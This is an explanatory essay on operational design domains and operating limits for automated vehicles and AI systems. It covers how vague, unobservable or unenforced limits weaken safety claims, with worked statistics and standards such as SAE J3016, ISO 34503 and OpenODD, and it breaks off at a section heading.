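# Operating limits for AI systems: how vague or unenforced limits weaken safety assurance

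## What operating limits are and what safety claims take from them

An operating limit is a stated condition on where, when, how or for what purpose people may use an AI system. Automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a parking space, is a simple example. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits the car to 30 km/h and to the parking area and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed the feature. In normal use, the feature can start only in a parking space or at a designated handover area.

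The manufacturer has to state that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, and that claim depends on these limits. The parent law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations, within the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. The claim therefore does not cover the same car driving itself along a main road at 50 km/h.

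Developers set limits because their systems work better in some conditions than in others. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, University of York guidance for the car industry, describes two common reasons for this. The vehicle's sensors may detect its surroundings poorly, for example when bright, low sunlight hits a camera. Or the sensors may work well enough, but the vehicle may be unable to act reliably because water or ice on the road lengthens its stopping distance.

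### Operating conditions and intended use

In driving, the full set of such conditions is usually called the operational design domain, or ODD. The standard definition comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard better known as J3016. An ODD is the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. EU law repeats the definition almost word for word.

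One of the standard's examples is a driverless truck that collects parts at a sea port and delivers them to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its ODD consists of the port, the specific roads on the route, and daytime. A feature has only one ODD, however many variables define it, and the feature works as designed only while every variable meets its criterion. After dark, the truck is outside its ODD even if it is on the right road.

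The manufacturer sets the limits of the ODD, and SAE International notes that it may do so for business reasons, such as revenue, as well as technical ones. Crossing a limit is therefore not always dangerous, but the manufacturer's evidence covers only operation within the limits, so nobody can say how dangerous crossing one is.

The SAE wording has its critics. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that it leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined, and proposes writing an ODD as a set of logical statements, each of them true or false at a given time and place. Shakeri's worked example has three:

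- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

The car is inside its ODD while all three are true. The example also shows, perhaps unintentionally, that a small difference in wording can change whether a safety claim applies. In Shakeri's plain-English version, the second condition limits the car to motorways "where pedestrians are prohibited", while the formula requires that no pedestrian be present. If somebody climbs out of a broken-down van and walks along the carriageway, the car is still inside its ODD on the English reading and the safety claim still applies, but on the formal reading the car has left its ODD and the claim lapses just when a pedestrian is at risk.

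The French transport ministry's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (DGITM, 2022) argues for keeping hazards of this kind out of the ODD. If the ODD listed the hazards that a system can manage, the system would be highly automated for some hazards and only partly automated for others. Drivers would have to know the list, and the system would return control to them unpredictably. The ministry instead proposes describing the road and the visibility in the ODD, and dealing with hazards and the system's responses separately, through driving scenarios. It admits that the two can't be fully separated, since fog and dense traffic affect what a system can detect. The argument still seems right for safety claims in general, because a limit that excludes difficult events, rather than difficult conditions, lets a manufacturer leave the hardest part of the job out of the claim.

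The operational domain is the set of conditions that a system actually meets in service, whether or not they fall within its ODD, the conditions it was designed for. Shakeri uses the term slightly differently, for the physical surroundings in which vehicles move, including terrain, infrastructure, weather and traffic, and treats the ODD as a subset of them. If a car park floods while a self-parking car is inside, the flood is part of the car's operational domain, even if the manufacturer didn't design the car for floods.

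In medicine and product law, operating limits mostly cover how a product is used, whereas in driving they cover the surroundings. A product's intended use is the purpose, users and subjects for which its maker offers it. A company might offer software that clinic staff use to check retinal photographs for eye disease in adults who have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of eye disease. Its accuracy would be measured on patients like these, so a doctor could infer little from the figures about how accurate it would be for a child. EU law calls this "intended purpose", both for medical devices and, in the AI Act, for AI systems more widely. The maker sets it through instructions, sales material and technical documents.

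Aviation has long used limits in a similar way. An aircraft's flight manual lists limitations, such as maximum speeds and weights, and the argument that the aircraft is safe assumes that crews keep to them. The European aviation regulator has borrowed the term ODD for machine-learning components. In all of these fields, the limit defines the situations that the maker's evidence has to cover, and users should not rely on that evidence outside them.

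### Who does what at Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to how the system and the human share the work. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while a human driver watches the road and responds to whatever the system misses. Tesla's Autopilot is an example. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in. A person need not watch the road but must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system also does all of the driving within its ODD, and it can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself, so the people on board are passengers.

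These roles follow from the design, whatever people do in practice. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, still has the role of driver.

According to SAE International, manufacturers design all Level 3 and 4 features to monitor and enforce their own ODDs, and to prevent operation outside them. Level 1 and 2 features also have ODDs, but the standard, J3016, explicitly contrasts them with the higher levels and does not describe them as enforcing their own limits. A Level 2 feature may therefore have a limit such as "motorways only" that only the driver enforces. J3016 is a vocabulary and imposes no requirements, so a "Level 4" label describes what the manufacturer meant to build, and evidence is still needed to show that the product stays within its ODD.

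A level alone also does not indicate how hard the driving is. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind physical barriers. A Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. An accurate description needs both the level and the ODD, except at Level 0, which has no automation, and Level 5, which has no ODD limits.

### The assurance case and its conditional claim

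An assurance case, which safety engineers usually call a safety case, is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) adopt this common definition in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, also from York. The application corresponds to the intended use, and the operating environment to the ODD.

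The main claim is therefore that the system is acceptably safe if the stated conditions hold. Tests and analysis under those conditions can support this claim, but they cannot by themselves establish that the system is safe in service. To establish that, the developer also needs the premise that either the conditions will always hold or the system will remain safe when they do not.

Hawkins and colleagues include the missing premise in their model argument. Their top-level claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. This rests on two claims, that the system is safe within its defined operating context and that it remains sufficiently safe outside it. The second claim covers both planned exits from that context, such as when a human operator takes control, and unplanned ones.

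They also ask for a separate argument, with evidence, that the developer has defined the context well enough. This request is reasonable because, according to *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, existing approaches specify the parts of the context in isolation and at an inconsistent, often inappropriate level of detail. A complete definition may be impossible for a system that works in an open environment.

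Hawkins and colleagues leave others to decide what counts as "sufficiently safe", and regulators have started to do so for cars. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which are built around a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

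The rules do not bind every carmaker at once. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the US road safety regulator's notice on the earlier draft, explains that each country in the underlying agreement would then begin its own process to bring some or all of the text into national law. Earlier rules also tied safety requirements to operating limits. DGITM cites a UN regulation on automated lane keeping that requires the system to be free from unreasonable risk within its design domain and declared boundaries.

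### Three duties that follow from a limit

Once a developer has defined the limits, Hawkins sets out what the safety argument for a road vehicle must show:

1. The vehicle operates safely by itself within the defined conditions.
2. The vehicle detects when those conditions no longer hold.
3. The vehicle then reaches a safe state, either by handing control back to a human driver or by reaching a minimum risk condition.

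For the first duty, the developer can use the ODD to design test environments and simulations, and to check whether the training and validation data cover the right conditions. If the ODD omits an important condition, the developer may not consider it during assurance, and Hawkins warns that unanticipated hazards could result.

If there is not enough evidence that a vehicle is safe inside its limits, the developer may have to add restrictions. This is legitimate, but a vehicle with narrower limits will tend to reach them more often on the same roads, so more of its safety will depend on the other two duties.

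Exits from the ODD are harder to detect when conditions change briefly. SAE International describes a Level 3 motorway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system continues with the help of a digital map or the vehicle ahead. When they disappear for longer, it asks the person to take over. The European Commission similarly lets a valet parking trip continue if a positioning error makes the car appear to leave its ODD and the system then confirms that it is still inside. Both allowances are sensible, since a car that stopped at every faded line would create new dangers. But someone has to decide how long a doubtful reading can last before it counts as an exit.

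The third duty falls on different parties at different levels. A Level 3 system asks a person to take over, and must ask early enough for the person to respond. A Level 4 system must manage by itself if nobody takes over. For driverless vehicles, the European Commission uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A self-parking car must go directly to that state when it recognises misuse or damage to itself. At Level 2 a person is already supervising, and much of the second and third duties may depend on that person's attention.

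### Four ways a limit can fail

An operating limit can let down the safety claim that rests on it in four ways:

- It is unclear, so that competent people disagree about whether a given road, patient or request falls inside it.
- It cannot be observed, because neither the system nor anyone overseeing it can measure the condition during operation.
- It is not enforced, so that the system keeps running outside the limit even when someone or something has detected the crossing.
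- It does not match the tests, because the developer gathered the evidence in conditions that differ from the stated ones or cover only part of them.

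## How a vague or unenforced limit weakens a safety claim

Suppose that a driverless truck causes 1 harmful event per million hours inside its operating limits and 100 per million hours outside them. The figures are invented. How much harm the truck does in service then depends on its outside share, the fraction of operating time that it spends outside the limits. If the outside share is f:

total harm rate = (1 − f) × inside rate + f × outside rate

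When f is 1%, driving inside the limits contributes 0.99 events per million hours and driving outside them contributes 1. The total is 1.99, about double the inside rate, and 1% of the driving causes about half of the events. When f is 5%, the total is 0.95 + 5 = 5.95, about six times the inside rate. Better driving inside the limits would hardly help in that case, since halving the inside rate would only lower the total to about 5.5.

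Tests inside the limits estimate only the rate inside them. If nobody has measured f, the total could lie anywhere between 1 and 100 per million hours, and if nobody knows the outside rate either, the total could exceed 100. A truck can therefore pass every test and still have a poor safety record if its operators ignore the limit on one trip in twenty.

The formula is a simple version of a more general definition. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) define a machine-learning component's failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of meeting, in use, each input that the component gets wrong. This probability depends on how the component is used as well as on the component itself, so an operator who extends a truck's shifts into the evening changes its failure probability even if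 the software stays the same.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how use outside the operating limits weakens a safety claim, using the example of a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. The component is allowed to miss a sign without warning in at most 0.002 of cases. If the car never left Germany and nothing there changed, the component could meet this requirement, at 99.99% confidence, by missing fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images. But cars cross into France, and Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the limits, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there. If 0.0005 of cases fall outside the limits, these assumed failures make up a quarter of the permitted 0.002,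 and the tests have to show a failure rate of no more than 0.0015. If 0.002 of cases fall outside, the assumed failures alone reach the maximum, and no test result from German roads could support the claim.

Assuming the system is certain to fail on French roads is pessimistic, since French stop signs look much like German ones. But a developer who wants to assume a lower probability of failure needs evidence from French roads, and collecting it is most of the work of extending the limits to France.

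Estimates of the share of cases outside the limit usually come from fleet records and expert judgement. A simple check can reduce the share that goes unnoticed. In the same example, trips abroad make up half of the outside cases and a GPS check catches 99% of those trips, so the unnoticed share falls from 0.0005 to about 0.00025.

### Test hours that nobody can classify

A developer who has seen no harmful events in n hours of testing can still put an upper bound on their rate. If the true rate is r events per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, so 3 million hours without a harmful event support a claim of at most one event per million hours.

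The rule assumes that events occur independently and at a steady rate, and that the test hours resemble the hours in the claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) separates these assumptions from the test result. The record shows that the system passed a number of tests, but the side claim that the statistical model is valid and applies needs its own evidence.

Now suppose the limit excludes "heavy rain" without defining it, and the testers cannot agree whether a fifth of their hours were inside or outside the limit. Only 2.4 million hours definitely count, so the bound for driving inside the limits rises to 1.25 in a million.

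That loss seems modest, and it would disappear if the truck met exactly the same mix of weather in service as in the tests, because the developer could then pool all 3 million hours and ignore the limit. A different mix can weaken the assurance much more. By the 3/n rule, the 600,000 disputed hours support a bound of only 5 events per million hours for driving in that sort of rain. An operator in a wetter region who interprets the limit loosely might spend half of the truck's hours in it. The evidence would then support a bound of only about 3 events per million hours, while the operator would believe that the truck was within its limits and that the bound was close to 1.

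A vague limit also lets the developer choose whether to count the disputed hours. Suppose one harmful event happened in the disputed rain. If that rain is inside the limits, the record is one event in 3 million hours, and the 95% upper bound is about 1.6 events per million hours. If it is outside, the record is no events in 2.4 million hours, and the bound is 1.25 per million hours. The developer gets the better figure by excluding the disputed hours, and the event with them, and can present the exclusion as caution.

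*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) identifies a related problem with logs that record failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. Assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such logs even when they try to use them conservatively. The paper describes tagging every decision of a safety monitor with the software version and the conditions, such as urban, daytime, dry, and 10–15 metres per second. In its invented log of six successive decisions, one clearly belongs to a neighbouring category because the car was briefly travelling at 15.1 metres per second. The paper also cites a US field trial that recorded vehicle data ten times a second with synchronised video, which analysts later labelled for lighting and weather. A developer can apply a definite limit to such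 recordings years later, but can't use them to determine what a vague term such as "heavy" means.

Vague limits also cause problems before testing. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) points out that the boundaries of a system's operational design domain (ODD) determine which objects and events the system must handle. If engineers are unsure of the boundaries, they may write an incomplete specification and then validate the system against it.

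### Boundaries redrawn after incidents

Suppose a fleet of trucks has ten incidents in a million hours, six of them at roadworks. The manufacturer decides afterwards that roadworks were outside the operating limits all along, and reports four incidents in a million hours, although the trucks drive exactly as before.

The new figure still wrongly includes the hours at roadworks. How much this matters depends on the share of hours spent there. If the trucks spent half of their time at roadworks, the true rate away from roadworks is four incidents in 500,000 hours, or 8 per million, which is twice the reported figure. If they spent only 5% of their time there, the true rate is about 4.2 per million and the reported figure is nearly right. In that case, the greater error is leaving out the rate at roadworks, which is 120 per million hours. The overall rate is still 10 per million, and it will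 stay there unless the trucks now keep away from roadworks.

Studies that compare driverless cars with human drivers face the same problem. Dividing crashes by miles is not enough if the two counts cover different driving. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cites a checklist under which researchers should match crashes with the corresponding exposure by geography, road type, operating conditions and ODD.

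Even if the manufacturer removes the right hours, choosing a boundary to fit past incidents makes the remaining record look better than it is. With ten incidents and a long list of possible conditions, someone can nearly always find a description that fits six of them, even if the incidents were scattered at random. The manufacturer may have good reason to exclude roadworks in future, but it needs hours collected after it fixed the new boundary to show the incident rate inside it.

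### Where an assurance case breaks

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, set out a small argument for automated trucks that run between logistics hubs. The trucks may use motorways and slip roads, but not in heavy snowfall. Their argument covers what happens when a truck leaves these limits. Combined with the invented rates used above, it gives an assurance case like this:

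- In service, the trucks cause at most 2 harmful events per million hours.
  - The limits are motorways and slip roads without heavy snowfall, and each of these terms has a definition.
  - Inside the limits, the trucks cause at most 1 harmful event per million hours.
    - They completed 3 million test hours without a harmful event.
    - Those hours were inside the limits and had the same mix of conditions as service.
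  - The trucks spend at most 1% of their hours outside the limits, and cause at most 100 harmful events per million hours there.
    - A truck measures road type and snowfall correctly.
    - It recognises from these measurements that it has left its limits.
    - It then brings itself to a safe stop.

Each of the four ways in which a limit can fail breaks a different part of the case.

| Failure | What it breaks | What more testing can do |
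|---|---|---|
| The limit is unclear | The definitions, and the claim that the test hours were inside the limits | Tighten the bound for undisputed conditions, but settle nothing about disputed ones |
| Nobody can observe the condition | The claim that the truck measures snowfall correctly, and so the 1% figure | Show how often the truck misses heavy snow, if the testers can measure it in some other way |
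| Nothing enforces the limit | The claim that the truck stops, and so the 1% figure | Nothing until the developer builds a control, and then show how reliably it works |
| The tests do not match the limit | The claim that the tests had the same mix of conditions as service | Repair the case, by adding hours in the missing conditions |

Testing can be slow even where it is the right remedy. If the tests left out slip roads, a further 10,000 hours on slip roads without a harmful event would support a bound no lower than 300 in a million for those roads. Testing is the wrong remedy for an unclear limit, and defining "heavy" snow would take far less work. With a fifth of the hours in dispute, the developer would need 3.75 million hours to get back to a bound of 1 in a million, and that bound would still not cover the disputed snow.

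Loba and colleagues show how a single failed measurement can prevent a working safeguard from starting. If the truck doesn't detect heavy snow, it won't begin a safe stop and will keep driving in weather it wasn't designed for. They propose tracking the rate of missed snowfall in service, along with the share of attempted stops that succeed. If too much snow goes undetected, the developer may have to change the sensors or narrow the ODD.

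It is easy to overlook the step between recognising an exit from the operational design domain (ODD) and acting on it. In one example, the general template for the safety argument includes no claim that the truck starts the manoeuvre, and the engineers add one when they adapt the template to the truck. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes what can happen without that assurance. A system may still be able to drive outside its ODD but no longer be able to bring itself to a safe stop. If something then fails, it could be "a matter of luck" whether the vehicle reaches safety.

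### Whether the overall harm rate is enough

One objection is that total harm is what matters to the public, and anyone with good records can measure it directly by dividing harmful events by hours of operation. This calculation doesn't require knowing how much of that time the system spent outside its limit, or where the limit was. If a fleet has run for long enough and its overall rate of harm is well below that of human drivers, a safety claim that applies only within the limit seems to add little.

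This is largely right for an established service that keeps running in the same places with much the same software. The overall rate is also the best check on the conditional claim, because the effects of a fleet often leaving its limits will appear in the total. But developers and regulators rely on safety claims most when deciding whether to launch or extend a service, and the overall rate is much less useful then.

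Operating data arrive too late to establish safety before launch. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a system that matched the average German driver would have fewer than one accident per 100,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need 300,000 hours without an accident to show this. A claim of one harmful event per million hours would require 3 million hours, which would take 100 trucks running nonstop nearly three and a half years. *Stochastic Modeling* calls it impractical to establish safety through such testing before mass deployment, because of the cost and possibly the risk to the public. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) restates an older conclusion that some systems must be so reliable that demonstrating it through failure-free operation alone would take an infeasible amount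 of testing.

Extending a service to a new place raises a different problem, because the crash rate from one place may not hold in another. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, matched 648 reported crashes of Waymo's driverless cars with about 116 million miles of driving in four US cities. The overall rate was 5.6 crashes per million miles, but the rate was 2.9 in Phoenix, about 7 in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 10.2 in Austin. Each city's miles are estimated from its share of Waymo's cumulative total. This would overstate the rate where the service was growing fastest, so the real differences between cities may be smaller.

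Jang then left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the others. A single pooled rate did far worse than models that let the crash rate vary by city. Even the better models give imprecise predictions for a new city. For Miami, Jang's 95% interval runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, too wide to settle whether to open a service there. Jang also treats each software release as a break in the record, since the cars may drive differently afterwards.

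Some service data still count after operating conditions change, but they count for much less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that stays in the same city as autumn and winter turn to spring and summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of driving in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones, and an assessor is 90% confident that the change makes the car no more likely to fail. Even so, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the colder months replace only about 120 from the warmer ones, and further driving in the colder months adds less and less.

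An operator moving from summer into winter could not make this argument. The assessor can justify that 90% only by comparing conditions in the two seasons, which requires a description much like an ODD. Reusing service data therefore depends on the kind of stated conditions that, according to the objection, are unnecessary.

An overall safety figure can also hide who bears the harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that acceptable safety requires more than a lower net risk than a human driver, and lists negligence, equity and the transfer of risk from one group to another among the complications. A fleet could halve injuries overall while doubling them among people who walk home at night, and only separate figures for different conditions would reveal that increase.

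### Whether loose wording leaves room for judgement

Another defence of vague limits is that sensible people can apply them. A limit such as "not in bad weather" lets an experienced operator weigh rain, spray, traffic and the state of the road together. Any single threshold will sometimes stop a truck that could have continued safely, and sometimes let one continue when it should have stopped. Sharp thresholds can also cause problems. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain* notes that a vehicle near a boundary could cross it many times unnoticed, possibly because of fixed switching points.

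These drawbacks are real, but a precise limit removes less judgement than the objection implies. Operators can still stop earlier than the limit requires, which lowers the harm rate if they judge well. They lose only the freedom to continue past the limit while still relying on the safety claim. This restriction is deliberate. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) describes an assurance argument as "useful only in its intended context", so developers have to state unambiguously what it does and does not guarantee.

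The safety case also records little about how operators use their judgement. Two operators with identical trucks and instructions might interpret "bad weather" so differently that one has an outside share of 1% and the other 5%. At the invented rates above, the second would cause three times as much harm per hour, and nobody could predict this from the documents.

The software in a driverless system has to compare a measurement with a threshold to determine whether to stop. If the stated limit doesn't give a threshold, a programmer will choose one, and the people who review the safety case may never see it.

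The objection is more persuasive against limits that try to define everything. Hawkins warns that very detailed ODD descriptions can become large and hard to manage, and suggests starting with a coarse description and adding detail about conditions found to affect the vehicle. A developer following this advice still needs a definite value for rain if rain affects the cameras, but can leave out cloud cover if it makes no difference.

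### Safety figures for each set of conditions

A single rate for operation inside the limits does not distinguish between the conditions there. *Stochastic Modeling* uses a mathematical model to show that safety can vary within one operational design domain (ODD), for example between intersections and the roads that connect them. Some recent work therefore calculates separate figures for different conditions and updates them while the system runs.

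Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for automated valet parking. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace which conditions contribute to it. They give each condition a unit and thresholds. Heavy rain, for example, means at least 0.77 cm an hour. They enter the conditions into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, along with estimates of how complete the training data are and how uncertain the model is. When the car's sensors detect rain, the network recalculates the probability that the object detector is working safely.

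This is a proof of concept, and experts supply most of the initial probabilities, so the score can be no better than their estimates. A limit can also be unclear even when it is stated in numbers. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use simulation results to refine the boundaries automatically. As printed, one resulting rule puts a car outside its ODD above about 44 km/h in certain light and visibility, while another puts it inside above about 57 km/h if the rain is below 1.84 cm an hour. Under these rules, a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain, in that light and visibility, is both inside and outside its ODD.

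*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) comes closer to a claim that evidence can correct. It divides the operational design domain (ODD) into situations, such as clear weather in daytime, and records successes and failures separately for each. The overall figure weights each situation by how often it occurs.

Herd and colleagues tried the method on an object detector, using labelled images of road scenes. The detector found 65% of the people across all conditions, and the large sample made this figure look very certain. It also found 65% in clear daytime scenes, but in fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22 people, which gave an estimate of 25% with a wide margin of uncertainty. A developer who saw only the pooled figure would have no reason to exclude fog. Herd and colleagues argue that a developer with the separate figures could restrict use in fog or collect more data there first.

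The method can also split a failure between situations when the record is doubtful. If the system assigns an 80% probability to having been in one situation and 20% to another, it adds 0.8 of a failure to the first situation's record and 0.2 to the second's. This is reasonable when the doubt is about a fact, such as what the weather was, but it does not help when people disagree about what the limit means, because then there is no fact for the percentages to estimate.

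Errors in sorting the evidence matter most in the categories with the least evidence. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved results from clear daytime scenes into other categories, the estimate for fog rose visibly after even small transfers, while the estimate for snowy nights, which had more data, changed only moderately. Finer categories make the shortage worse, since ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, many of which will have almost no data. The overall figure also depends on the list of situations being complete, so it leaves out any condition that nobody thought to define.

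## Writing a limit that can be checked

A limit is clear enough to check if two people with the same records of a trip would agree on when the system was inside it. Limits often fail this test because they lack something simple, such as a unit or an averaging time. A developer can avoid the usual gaps in six steps:

1. List the conditions that affect safety, such as rain, darkness and road type.
2. Choose a measurable quantity for each condition. Rain might become a rain rate, and darkness a light level.
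3. Set a threshold for each quantity, with units and the time over which to average the measurement.
4. State any forbidden combinations of conditions that are acceptable on their own, such as rain and high speed.
5. Say what applies to conditions that are not on the list.
6. Name the person or organisation that owns the limit, and so settles disputes about it and approves changes.

The last step matters because several parties may write limits for the same vehicle. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), also known as ISO 34503, is the international standard for describing operational design domains (ODDs). In its example, a city council writes an ODD when it buys a transport service, while the manufacturer writes one to state what its vehicle can do. Under the standard, the manufacturer sets the boundary, but the developer should compare its ODD with the stakeholders' requirements before deployment.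 If the council's document allows rain of up to 10 mm an hour and the manufacturer's allows only 5, someone has to say which figure binds the operator. It is sensible to let anyone tighten the limit but only the limit's owner loosen it, since the owner has the evidence.

### Standard lists of conditions

Published taxonomies help with the first two steps. An influential early one is the British specification PAS 1883. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, divides operating conditions into three groups:

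- Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as road types, junctions, tunnels and the road surface.
- Environmental conditions cover weather, fog, smoke, light and radio or satellite connections.
- Dynamic elements cover traffic and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

ISO uses the same three groups. PAS 1883 has since become a guide to applying the international standard, according to *Operational design domain* (2025), a notice from BSI, the British standards body.

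A developer who works through these lists is less likely to forget about fallen leaves or mirages. But both documents give all attributes equal weight, so the developer still has to find out which ones affect a particular vehicle. The grouping can also separate things that occur together. PAS 1883 lists rain under the environment and standing water under scenery, so a developer who consulted only the weather section could write a rain limit and overlook the water that rain leaves behind.

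Khastgir also specifies how to measure many conditions. Wind speed needs an average, preferably over 2 to 10 minutes, and a gust value, the highest three-second average. A rain rate in millimetres per hour needs a stated interval and area, because rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres. A gauge reading averaged over one minute may therefore differ greatly from the average for a weather-radar square several kilometres wide. ISO requires whoever writes the ODD to give an objective measurement for every attribute.

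The ISO standard also makes broad wording risky, because an ODD that permits a broad attribute permits everything under it. A manufacturer that lists "rainfall" without qualification claims that its vehicle can drive in a cloudburst. If the vehicle can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, the ODD needs to include that figure. An ODD that names a zone includes everything inside the zone unless the manufacturer explicitly excludes it.

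Even worked examples in the standards contain vague limits. Khastgir reproduces a checklist and a prose version of the ODD for the Capri project, an off-road trial of driverless vehicles at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The checklist permits snow and standing water in "small depths only" but gives no figure. The prose version permits snow and standing water on the ground without mentioning depth, so a vehicle facing 10 cm of water would be within its limits under that version but probably outside them under the checklist. The prose version also permits rain of up to 10 mm an hour but omits the interval and area that PAS 1883 itself requires.

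The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, published a third list for managed fleets of Level 4 vehicles. AVSC (2020) recommends starting from a map of the actual routes, because labels such as "arterial road" are subjective. Its lexicon defines everyday words with numbers. For example, moderate rain is 2.6 to 7.6 mm an hour, and the second most severe of its five fog levels means visibility of 61 to 244 metres.

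Terms such as "moderate rain" are meant mainly for explaining a service to the public. A vehicle described as able to operate in "moderate rain" may not measure rain at all, because the label stands in for how much the rain obstructs its sensors. AVSC warns that such terms may be unsuitable for judging afterwards how a vehicle should have behaved. Passengers can use the label to judge roughly when a service will run, but a safety case must also state the quantity the vehicle measures.

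### Limits as sets of permitted conditions

Mathematically, an ODD is a set of permitted conditions. Suppose that n numbers describe the conditions at a given moment, such as rain rate, visibility and speed. Together they define a point x in an n-dimensional space. Each rule i permits a set of points Rᵢ, and the ODD consists of the points that all r rules permit:

D = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rᵣ

The vehicle is inside its operational design domain (ODD) whenever x is in D. Because Shakeri's statements depend on place as well as time, a statement can be true at the car and false 200 metres ahead. Shakeri also distinguishes the ODD, which may contain infinitely many points, from its specification, which is the finite list of statements that defines it.

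Rules that each restrict a single quantity cannot forbid a combination of values that are allowed individually. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. Two separate entries, "speed up to 70 km/h" and "rain permitted", would wrongly allow 70 km/h in rain. The correct rule is that speed must not exceed 70 km/h, or 40 km/h if the rain rate is above zero. Khastgir notes that a checklist may fail to capture such dependencies, and that sentences can capture them.

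Treating the ODD as a set also lets developers define when two ODDs are equivalent. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls two ODDs similar if they generate the same set of outputs, ignoring negligible sets of inputs. In the paper's example, one ODD has two non-negative quantities that add up to at most 2, and the output is their sum. The other has a single quantity between 0 and 2, which is also the output. Both produce every number from 0 to 2, so they count as similar. This definition could help developers compare datasets, but it is too weak for comparing safety, because a dangerous output might be rare in one ODD and common in the other. Christensen and colleagues leave the frequency and danger of outputs to later work.

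The set notation also shows why the fifth step is necessary. If hail is not one of the n quantities, no rule restricts it, and the vehicle remains inside its ODD in any hailstorm. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, addresses this in its concept document for the OpenODD format. The author of an ODD chooses either a permissive default, which allows whatever the ODD does not mention, or a restrictive one, which forbids it. A blank ODD therefore permits everything in the underlying taxonomy under a permissive default and nothing under a restrictive one.

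A restrictive default is usually better for a safety claim, because an omission then reduces service rather than safety. With a permissive default, an author who forgets to mention lane width has claimed that an ordinary car can use a lane 1.5 metres wide. But a restrictive default can forbid only what the taxonomy contains. If the taxonomy has no entry for hail, the software cannot detect that the ODD omits it. The concept document therefore treats completeness as relative to a chosen list.

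ASAM released the first full version of OpenODD in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). Developers can write an ODD as a spreadsheet, in a simple text format (YAML) or in a language for test scenarios, and translate it between these formats. Its main advantage over a written document is that software can apply it. ASAM's intended uses include checking whether a recording or test scenario lies inside the ODD, and listing the scenarios that a new version adds or removes. A test engineer could also use it to look for contradictions, such as the valet-parking rules described earlier, which put a car travelling at 60 km/h both inside and outside its limits.

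Software can read a vague limit as easily as a precise one. The concept document requires units for numerical quantities and a definite boundary between inside and outside the limit, but one of its code samples defines rain only as none, light, moderate or heavy, so someone still has to decide which word describes the weather.

### From "not in heavy rain" to a rule

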